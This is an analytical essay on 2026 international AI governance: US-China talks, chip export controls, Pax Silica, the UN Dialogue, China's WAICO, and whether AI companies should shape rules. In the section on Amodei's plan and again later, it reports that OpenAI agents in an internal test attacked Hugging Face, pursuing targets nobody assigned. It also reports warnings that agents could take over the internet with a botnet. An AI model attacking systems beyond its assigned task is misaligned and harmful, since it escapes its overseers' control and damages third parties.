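Few people say outright that China should stay outside an agreement permanently. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, comes fairly close, though he was arguing about industry. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, he called the AI race "a fundamental struggle for the architecture of the 21st century" and said the United States must win it in technology, market share and supply chains. A victory that complete would leave China little reason to join one. However, the State Department has said that Pax Silica, the coalition Helberg runs, is not meant to isolate any country.

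Permanently excluding China would also be expensive for American companies. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, cites an estimate that Chinese open-weight models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Both sides have begun shutting each other out. Chinese authorities, for example, have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models.

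A milder position is that the allies should agree first and invite China afterwards. The nearest official proposal was for a US-led coalition to shape AI rules, which MacCarthy and Schonander say was raised at a G7 meeting in mid-2026. They would keep any such coalition separate from the talks with China. The invitation would mean little unless the coalition published terms that China could realistically meet.

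Others favor competing with China on technology while talking to it about accidents. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, argue that neither country is ready to slow down but they still have plenty to discuss. The Trump administration has in practice done both. Bessent leads the AI dialogue with Beijing, and his department helped write the November rule that cut China's access to chips.

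### McGuire's "maximum pressure"

Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. He proposes competing and talking with China now and leaving an agreement for later. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written just before the May summit, he accepts that both countries want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and that this will eventually take cooperation. But he doesn't believe China will cooperate in good faith yet.

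McGuire thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists misusing a model. He expects them to see any limit on China's AI as arms control, which Chinese military strategists have described as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. He reads the mismatched Geneva talks of 2024 as a sign that Beijing uses safety dialogues to seek technology.

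McGuire draws a comparison with the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington and Moscow had reached no substantive nuclear agreement before it, but within nine months they had signed a hotline agreement and a limited test ban. Chinese leaders have not had a comparable scare over AI. He sees three ways to change their minds: let China catch up and hope it acts responsibly, wait for an AI disaster, or widen the American lead until Beijing wants limits for its own protection.

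He chooses the last of these. He estimates that tighter export controls could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. Chinese leaders might then accept modest limits on both countries because they feared American systems, and they would comply because they expected the United States to catch any cheating. Until then, the two governments would discuss only safety, not export controls.

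McGuire therefore doesn't plan to trade chips for safety promises. Peter Salib comes closer to a trade in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). He argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it in second place permanently, and that the United States should use the threat of "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The threat only works if Washington would drop it once China agreed, so at some point the United States would have to risk a smaller lead. McGuire's plan avoids that difficulty, but an America two years ahead would have less reason to limit itself than it has now, and he doesn't explain why it would do so.

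### Distillation and the fear of containment

McGuire's distrust gained some official support on 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, when the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting knowledge from American models "at an industrial scale". The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said which American systems each had distilled and why, according to The Business Times' *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026).

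China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless the next day. It said distillation was common practice among developers everywhere, suggested that American companies might be copying Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. The ministry seems to have been denying theft more than distillation. The six companies did not respond to requests for comment.

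The dispute matters to the allies-first view because distillation can reduce a company's need for the computing power that chip controls are meant to deny it. Anyone who believes the agencies' accusation will want to share less with China and have allied companies check who is using their models. But China's ministry said in the same statement that it was still willing to hold talks, so the accusation didn't end the dialogue.

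The worry in Beijing is that safety is a pretext. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). Xi had objected in July to "overstretching the national security concept". McGuire's plan would probably confirm this suspicion, since it pairs safety talks with an open effort to keep China behind. MacCarthy and Schonander see no conflict between chip controls and talks, but they warn against using the talks to limit what Chinese models can do.

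One reply is that an agreement doesn't need trust. Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and "enforceable brakes". But enforcing a brake on a Chinese developer would require checking what happens in Chinese data centres, and a coalition without China couldn't send inspectors there. The Korea Times asks only that each side see enough of the other's fears and precautions to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness.

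### The network of testing institutes

Allied governments have been comparing their testing methods since November 2024, when they founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China has not joined. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government announced this in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

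The network finished its first guidance document around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers tests in which software, often another model, grades the answers. It advises evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring, to check whether the questions might have been in a model's training data, and to adjust their prompts so that they don't underestimate the model's abilities. It does not cover red-teaming, tests of agents, or studies of whether a model makes people better at a task such as building a weapon.

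Those omissions include much of what a government would want to keep secret. The guidance itself is public, so a laboratory in Hangzhou can use it as easily as one in Toronto. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute likewise wants evaluators to publish their aims and methods but withhold biological and cyber test data and successful ways of defeating a model's safeguards.

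Some pairs of countries work together more closely. Britain and Australia agreed in 2026 to share insights on what AI systems can do, research emerging risks together and exchange staff, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. Such an arrangement supports the argument from trust fairly well, but the network's public work doesn't seem to require China's absence. Bessent himself wanted to discuss testing methods with the Chinese in Shenzhen.

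None of this work restrains Chinese developers. Only five of China's ten leading developers reported any safety test results with a release over the past year, according to Concordia AI, a research group whose figures appeared in The Korea Times. A rule agreed among allies could require such results from OpenAI but not from DeepSeek.

Supporters of the coalition can answer that chip controls don't need China's consent. A company without enough processors can't train the largest models, whatever its views on testing. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the coalition depend on whether its members control the chips.

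### Pax Silica and its missing suppliers

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel, to reduce reliance on suppliers that could use that reliance to apply pressure. By the June 2026 summit it included 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Jeffrey Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean defends the group but reports complaints that it is unfocused and non-binding, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

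The United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November, a supply-chain agreement, before the Shenzhen summit. Its text, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls on them to jointly protect sensitive technology, including the materials and knowledge needed to make it, whose theft would give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. It also calls on them to protect the infrastructure behind AI supply chains, such as ports, power and communications.

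The signatories plan working groups on five subjects:

- policies that encourage innovation;
- the use of AI in important industries;
- supply chains;
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs;
- AI security and resilience.

The last group might take up the risks of frontier systems. But the declaration doesn't require anyone to test a model, and it sets no penalty for a member that sells to China. The signatories also didn't fully agree on what to call the technology. According to a footnote, "super intelligence" refers to "artificial intelligence" for some of them.

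Taiwan and the Netherlands, two of the most important chip suppliers, did not sign. Taiwan makes the processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Germany and the European Union did not sign either, but The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists both as members, along with the Netherlands. The signing took place at a "Founders Retreat", so the organisers may not have asked these later members yet.

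The Dutch government, however, does not want Washington to decide what ASML may sell. Its trade minister announced that the Netherlands was joining Pax Silica during a June visit on which he also lobbied against the Match Act, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). That bill would let the United States restrict ASML's sales and servicing of older machines in China, an important market for the company.

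If the coalition cut off chips, China could also withhold materials that chipmakers need. It is the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%, according to International Energy Agency data in The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* (2026).

### The November chip rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but renting time on them abroad appeared to be legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips while demand inside China fell.

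The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November closes much of that route. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 processors, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

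The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Singapore belongs to the testing network and had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before, yet Washington listed it among the countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The suspicion was reasonable, given how many chips Chinese firms had been renting in the region. But a club that promises members easier access to chips will find it harder to recruit if joining doesn't bring that access.

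Some members are already dealing with Beijing on their own. Within days of signing, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister discussed cooperation on AI in healthcare and manufacturing, according to The Standard. Australia's dialogue may well be useful for safety, but separate talks also let China deal with coalition members one at a time, before they have agreed on terms for admitting it.

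Sebastian Mallaby, a colleague of McGuire's at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the attempt to hold China back has already failed. In an interview with The Wire China, he argued that the United States should instead make a safety agreement with China, as it did with the Soviet Union on nuclear weapons. McGuire responds to such objections by arguing that the controls have slowed China considerably and that the loopholes are a policy choice. He expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026.

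The US government has left some of the loopholes open. A House committee said in November that the government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters headline listed by the Council on Foreign Relations. Bessent said the next day that he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's chip exports. He also said, as Mint reported, that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was developing its own. The committee's figure and Bessent's statement about orders may both be true, since approved sales are not always completed.

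Bessent's remark gives some support to the objection that controls push China to build its own chip industry. If Chinese companies no longer want the H200, withholding it gives little leverage over Beijing. But these companies had been renting advanced American chips across South-East Asia, which they would have had little reason to do if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful. The leverage probably still exists, though it will shrink as Chinese chipmakers improve, and McGuire's plan works only if it lasts until Beijing is ready to negotiate.

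## The case for including every affected country

If an agreement began with the United States and China, or with the United States and its allies, most governments would see the text only after others had written it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI could not be "governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs to take part, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

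People who want every affected country included tend to argue from fairness or effectiveness. The fairness argument is that people who bear a risk should have some say in the rules about it. The effectiveness argument is that an agreement will fail if companies and users can escape it by going to a country that never joined. Speakers often combine the two arguments, but they lead to different lists of participants.

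### Who has a claim, and who has leverage

The UN based its case for inclusion on fairness when it opened its first worldwide meeting on AI governance. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), countries with advanced AI sectors have mostly shaped the existing rules, and the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. A bank in Nairobi could lose its customers' savings to a model whose developer has no office in Kenya. Rich countries can be shut out too. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* noted in June 2026 that even the EU's cyber agency had only just received an invitation to use Mythos.

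Rules written by two rivals may also cause resentment. If the United States and China adopted the limit of 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose, a laboratory in Brazil or India could not train a model as large as DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company has already trained. A government that had no part in choosing the limit would struggle to defend it at home and might make little effort to find data centres that exceeded it.

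Laos has the same claim to take part as Germany under the fairness argument. The argument may also extend beyond governments, since a government can represent its citizens badly. In July the UN's telecommunications agency launched the AI for Good Global Commission, which brings together heads of state, UN leaders and technology executives. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that no civil society groups or academics had seats. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who signed a letter of protest, argued that groups working with vulnerable people are the first to hear when AI harms those people.

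The effect argument supports including a narrower group of countries, those that could help enforce a rule, such as the chip suppliers Taiwan and the Netherlands, or provide a way around it, such as Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies have rented American chips. France and the United Arab Emirates could also bind Mistral AI and G42, respectively, which are based there and which neither the US nor the Chinese government controls. Any state with electricity and chips might also host a company trying to escape limits at home.

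The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). For now, all other countries share the remaining 10% or so, but their share could grow quickly if developers began to move there.

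Under the effect argument, the number of countries that must take part depends on the rule. A cap on training might need only one or two dozen, because few countries have enough chips for a very large training run. A rule against misusing open-weight models would need nearly every country, because someone can download such a model in one country and use it to attack another, and only the police in the first can easily reach the attacker in person.

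The list of countries needed to make an agreement work and the list of UN members conflict most over Taiwan. Taiwan's chip industry makes it one of the first to invite under the first list, but it is not a UN member, so a meeting that gives every UN member a seat would leave it out.

### The UN Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page describes it as a platform where governments and others discuss cooperation and share good practice. The Dialogue can't issue rules or inspect anyone. A July 2025 draft of its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), also limited it to non-military AI. Under that draft, it could not discuss the promise about military decisions that Bessent claimed after Shenzhen.

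The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Komaitis (2026) wrote in *The Internet Had a North Star* that the American and Chinese representatives joined the conversations but were reluctant to make collective commitments.

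Tanner and colleagues report that in the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN received beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning skills, computing power and institutions for countries that lack them. Most other groups put safety first. Countries without a data centre have little to regulate, so their governments understandably care more about catching up. Governments are also the ones that would sign an agreement, and a forum in which all of them are equal will probably spend much of its time on access.

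The two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh it against the risks;
- gaps in infrastructure, computing power and skills persist;
- human rights, and children in particular, need protection;
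- no government or company can govern AI alone.

None of these would stop a frontier developer from doing anything. The co-chairs also recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

The second session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have the harder task of holding consultations so that governments can agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a review in September 2027 of the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement on digital cooperation from which the Dialogue came. The understandings would carry more weight than a summary by two ambassadors, but they would not be a treaty. The General Assembly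 has authorised no sessions after the second, so its members will have to decide whether the Dialogue continues.

### The organisation in Shanghai

China has founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries including China signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, although countries usually have to ratify such an agreement before it takes effect. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai and committed to the UN Charter and to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The article mentions no power to inspect data centres or make rules for members.

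Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South. He also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Governments had asked for this kind of help in their submissions to the UN. China Economic Review describes WAICO as a push to shape governance outside the UN system, but Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had launched in 2023.

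Brazil, Indonesia, Ethiopia, Russia and Pakistan are among the founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* gives what looks like the complete list. Supercar Blondie is an unusual source for diplomatic news, but its list includes every founder that Xinhua and China Economic Review name, and adds Malaysia, Kenya and South Africa. If the list is right, WAICO includes two of the South-East Asian countries where Chinese companies rented American chips, but none of the main suppliers of chips or chipmaking machines.

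WAICO therefore improves fairness more than effectiveness. Developing countries are founding members, but the gain in fairness is limited because China proposed the organisation, hosts it and has far more AI companies than any other member. Still, not every founder has sided with China. Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

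Governments have also met at AI summits at Bletchley Park in Britain (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). The summit series has no charter or fixed membership. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) explains that the host has usually decided whom to invite, and that each summit has largely followed its host's priorities.

Britain invited 27 countries and the European Union to Bletchley Park. China, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Chile and the Philippines all attended, so the summit was not limited to the countries with the best laboratories. All the guests signed a declaration on the first day, and a smaller group of leaders agreed a further statement on safety testing on the second. The Seoul summit had the same guest list and the same division between the full group and a smaller one. Companies from several continents, including at least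 one from China, also made voluntary safety pledges in Seoul.

France invited many more countries to its summit, expecting more than 90 to attend, and added subjects such as work and culture. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the final declaration. Summit declarations are not legally binding, so a host can achieve only what it persuades the other participants to accept.

Elonnai Hickok of the Global Network Initiative, a group that promotes human rights in the technology industry, told Komaitis that neither the summits nor the UN Dialogue had produced many lasting ways for countries to act together. This seems a little harsh on the early summits, since Velasco and colleagues credit them with helping to create the national safety institutes, several of which still work together.

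### A core group beside a wider forum

Velasco and colleagues, who include researchers from Oxford, Tsinghua University and Google DeepMind, wanted to keep the small group's speed without excluding everyone else. In a memo written just before the Paris summit, they proposed splitting the summit series in two. They called the halves Track 1 and Track 2, which are unrelated to the official and unofficial tracks of diplomacy.

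In the first half of each annual summit, a core group of leading AI countries would negotiate on the most capable systems. The big AI companies would attend as observers if only states could be members. The second half would bring in a broader set of countries to discuss how AI could serve the public. Between summits, officials would meet to check on earlier promises and respond to new research. The core group would run the steering committee and choose hosts two years ahead from bids by its own members.

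The memo suggests choosing the core group by each candidate's AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, experts and regulation. Its tentative list has sixteen members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States.

The table compares this list with the other two bodies for six governments that matter for different reasons. The WAICO column relies on Supercar Blondie's list.

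| Government | Why it matters | UN Dialogue | WAICO | Proposed core group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Makes the leading processors | No | No | No |
| Netherlands | Home of ASML, which makes chip-printing machines | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Home of the developer G42 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Malaysia | Hosts data centres with advanced chips | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazil | Large market with its own AI law | Yes | Yes | No |
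| Ethiopia | Exposed to harm, with little AI industry | Yes | Yes | No |

China is the only country on both the WAICO list and the core list. The core list has no member from Africa or Latin America, while the European Union and five of its member states would fill six of the sixteen places. Velasco and colleagues concede that it is not straightforward to decide which countries are "AI-leading", and their criteria don't settle it. Selecting strictly by computing power would leave little more than the United States and China. Brazil has a better claim than some of the listed countries if regulation counts, and Malaysia also belongs on the list if the purpose is to stop developers from moving.

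A deeper problem is that the wider forum would give countries outside the core group a say on the benefits of AI, while the core group negotiated over the dangers. Ethiopia complains that it bears risks that others create, and a seminar on public-interest AI doesn't address that complaint. Velasco and colleagues reply that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with broader AI questions. These countries do take part in the UN Dialogue, but it can't set rules for frontier systems.

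### Acting without Washington and Beijing

Middle powers, such as South Korea, Brazil and Canada, could start an agreement without the United States and China. Several governments already have the beginnings of a common rule. Brazil and South Korea have passed laws, the European Union and India have issued guidance, and the United Arab Emirates has a framework for frontier risks, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026).

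The article sets out a plan from the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, for a compact on four dangers: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape control. The compact would cover models trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations or more whose abilities also go well beyond those of earlier models. This computing threshold is a hundred to a thousand times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Developers would test these models before release and report serious incidents, perhaps within 72 hours.

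The Strategic Foresight Group wants the United States and China in the compact, but other governments could adopt most of it without them because they control access to their own markets. If the European Union, India, Brazil, Japan and South Korea all required the same test results before anyone could sell a large model to their citizens, OpenAI and Moonshot would each have to produce the results or give up those customers. Under a 72-hour reporting rule, these governments would also learn of accidents that American companies don't have to report to the federal government.

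This leverage has gaps. It applies when a company sells a model, but not when the company uses a system only in its own laboratory. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in an internal test. A developer could also withhold its best model from strict countries. Anthropic withheld Mythos from most of the world, though for its own commercial and security reasons. And people can download open-weight models without a sales contract.

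Countries would have more leverage by withholding supplies than by restricting access to their markets. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together refused to supply chips and chipmaking equipment to anyone who rejected the rules, even American developers would be affected. But the Dutch government resists limits on ASML's sales even to China, so it is unlikely to cut off the United States to enforce a safety rule. Most of these governments also depend on American protection.

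Middle powers disagree about what they want. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 34 countries joined the United States in a statement on AI opportunity that favours growth. Three weeks later, 28 countries signed up with China in Shanghai. A coalition of middle powers would have to recruit from governments that the United States and China were already courting. It could probably agree on testing and incident reports sooner than on anything that would cause its members to lose chips or investment.

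### Slow talks and an American refusal

Large meetings are slow. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said in Geneva that finding agreement among 193 member states is "almost impossible", Stokel-Walker reported. If each state had a 95% chance of accepting a change, the rate assumed earlier for smaller groups, all 193 would accept it about once in 20,000 attempts.

That figure is too pessimistic, because governments often follow their neighbours or allies, and the General Assembly can decide by majority vote. But a majority can't make an unwilling state sign a treaty. Negotiators can write a treaty that every state will accept, which may require very little, or a strict one that the most important states refuse. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) similarly says that the inclusiveness that makes the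 Dialogue legitimate also makes substantive agreement harder.

Some demands that seem to dilute an agreement, such as those for capacity-building, may be worth accepting because they can start a bargain. Malaysia has little reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres as a favour, but it might do so in return for computing time or trained staff. However, China is already offering training, and if it doesn't require inspections in return, any offer that does will have to be more generous.

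The United States is harder to bargain with. At the APEC meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This weakens the case for a worldwide agreement more than the case for starting with two countries, because Trump still talked about "joint guardrails" with Xi the next day. Without the United States, a global treaty would leave out about three-quarters of the computing power that the UN panel counted. The other countries could still agree on requirements for models sold in their markets, and leave the treaty open for a later American government to join.

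Supporters of wide membership answer both objections by saying that a small group can draft an agreement and a larger one can adopt it. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a framework agreement with annexes that governments could negotiate and put into practice. Under such a design, all countries might agree on the general text, which would cover aims, assistance and accident reporting. Countries with laboratories, chips or large data centres would write the technical annexes and revise them as algorithms improved. Ethiopia, for example, would not need to join negotiations on chip tracing.

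The same method might even get around Trump's refusal. He could sign a text with Xi and call it bilateral, and other governments could then write the same limits into their own laws without anyone having to describe the result as global regulation.

This answers the effect argument fairly well, because that argument depends on whether Malaysia enforces the rule, whoever wrote it. It only partly answers the fairness argument. A country can refuse a finished text, but if it depends on American or Chinese technology, it may have a lot to lose by refusing. The drafters could do better by sending out an early version and answering the comments, much as the UN gathered submissions for six months before two days of talks in Geneva. Kenya, which went to Bletchley Park and belongs to the network of testing institutes, could then object while the wording was still open. Washington and Beijing would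 probably take its objections more seriously the more they needed its help with enforcement.

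## Whether AI companies should negotiate, advise or only be bound

Kenya could refuse to sign a treaty it had no part in writing, but OpenAI and Moonshot AI would have no such choice because only governments sign treaties. Their engineers would still have to carry out much of what the treaty required. A frontier developer could influence the text by negotiating alongside its government or by advising it. Otherwise, it would be bound without having had any say.

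People in this debate disagree about how much influence AI companies should have over the rules, though few think the companies should be free to ignore what governments agree. The argument became much more concrete in September 2026, when the head of one AI developer proposed his own rules.

### Amodei's plan and its reception

On 12 September, eight days before American and Chinese officials met in New York, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had gone after targets nobody gave them. He worried that in six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

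He proposed three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as its employees. The evaluators check safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
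- The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. Amodei gave companies a large part in the second step but left the third to governments.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk of xAI also backed Amodei, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a variation of the plan within hours. Of the three, Altman made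 the most definite promise.

The Chinese government focused more on Amodei's request, elsewhere in the essay, that Washington keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stop Chinese firms from using data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry called this "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) also quotes a Global Times editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

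Stan remarks that the commerce ministry treated a blog post by Amodei, a chief executive, as if it were White House policy. This was partly understandable, since many American officials also wanted what he was asking for. In November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to chips, much as he had suggested, though for its own reasons.

Trump and the Chinese foreign ministry rejected Amodei's plan on the same Monday, for nearly opposite reasons. Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. A summit with Xi did not obviously change his mind. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported his refusal at the start of October, about seven weeks before he spoke of "joint guardrails" after Shenzhen. Amodei had the support of his main competitors but could not get either government to take up his plan.

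### What the companies know and control

The best argument for involving AI companies is that governments may not know which systems exist. About 1,200 agents took part in the July test at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face attack. Roughly 95% of them ran on an internal research model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight. A negotiator who had studied every model on the market would still have missed that one.

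The companies also control the buildings that inspectors would need to enter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how the United States and China could check on each other. Inspectors could first count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure that nobody removed any. The data centre's operator would then keep a record of the chips' work to show that it was not training a prohibited model. Inspectors could repeat part of that work on computers that both sides trusted and compare the results.

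Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast internal connections but a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry answers to users' questions, but not the much larger amount of data that chips in different places exchange when training one model together. A company's own engineers would know far better than a diplomat whether such a limit would disrupt its ordinary business.

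The report assumed that governments would by then play a major part in developing AI. In 2026 private firms still ran the leading American projects, so the methods would require more cooperation from companies than the report implies.

Companies can also make a rule unworkable. If a treaty covered only large data centres, a developer could spread a training run across many small ones. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small sites too. An engineer who knew how to do this could tell the negotiators about the gap, or keep quiet and use it later. Negotiators therefore have good reason to consult engineers early, but not to let the engineers' employers approve the final wording.

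### What the companies stand to gain

Critics of the companies reply that a developer profits from the rules it helps write. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and grants that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed limits for everyone.

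Others think the limits themselves would be good for business. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as a way of raising rivals' costs, in which Anthropic accepts a burden voluntarily and then asks the state to impose it on competitors. The Italian newspaper argues that Anthropic plays both roles in what the economist Bruce Yandle called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained from the ban because it closed the legal shops.

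In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, similarly accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture", meaning an industry's control over the rules that are supposed to restrain it. He said the resulting state laws were hurting start-ups. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* extended the argument to the September plan, claiming that only rich, established developers would be able to comply with heavy rules.

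Part of this charge is that compliance burdens small firms more, since a risk report may cost a small developer almost as much as a large one. But lawmakers can exempt small firms. According to The Decoder, Anthropic proposed a testing law in June 2026 that would apply only above certain thresholds, which the company said would limit the duties to models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. A start-up that builds a scheduling assistant would have nothing to report, but one about to catch up with Anthropic would have to start complying just as it became a serious competitor.

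A slowdown could also keep the leader ahead if all developers improve at the same reduced rate. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI," which supports Sacks's suspicion. However, if AI is speeding up the development of AI, the company with the best model has the most to lose from a limit on that process. Whether a slowdown helps the leader therefore depends on the details of the limit, and Sacks's charge is too general to settle the question.

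Anthropic's warnings might be correct even if the company would profit. But the case for including companies is weaker if negotiators cannot check such warnings, because a company's superior knowledge is of limited use to a government that cannot verify it. Il Foglio points out that Amodei did not explain how he arrived at his forecast of six to twelve months.

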